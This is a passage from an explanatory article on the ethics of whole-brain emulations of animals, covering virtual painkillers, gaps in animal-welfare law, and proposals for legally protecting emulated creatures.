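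Sandberg told Live Science that researchers could give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems. A virtual painkiller could be far more precise than a real one. It could silence the nociceptors, which would stop nociception altogether, or only the amygdala neurons that respond to noxious stimuli, as Corder and colleagues did in living mice. The second option would preserve the withdrawal reflex for study. Neither would help researchers study the unpleasantness of pain, because they would need the silenced neurons to be active.

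The principle is sensible for mice, but it protects an emulation only as well as people protect the original animal. The European Union's rules on animal experiments, for example, cover vertebrates and cephalopods but not flies or worms. The principle also gives no guidance on a rewired control network, which is not a copy of any animal, or on an organism that evolved inside a computer. Sandberg has worried about one such case, Rodney Cotterill's CyberChild, a simulated infant with only 21 neurons in each brain region. CyberChild concerns him more than far larger simulations of generic brain tissue, because its regions formed something closer to a whole organism.

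Chomanski accepts that emulation is likely enough to deserve ethical attention and asks who would protect the emulated animals. Anyone with access to the computer could alter or delete them, and they could not leave or complain. He doubts that existing institutions would be enough. The US Animal Welfare Act, for example, excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most. He suggests that emulated humans could pay competing agencies for protection, but emulated mice could not make such an agreement.

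He proposes instead that other people could sue on behalf of abused emulations and keep part of the damages. This would give outsiders a reason to look for abuse, although he admits it would also give them a financial interest in finding some. A harder problem is what the plaintiff would have to prove, since no court could establish that the software had suffered. Under Sandberg's principle, the plaintiff would only have to show that the same treatment would have been illegal if done to the living animal.
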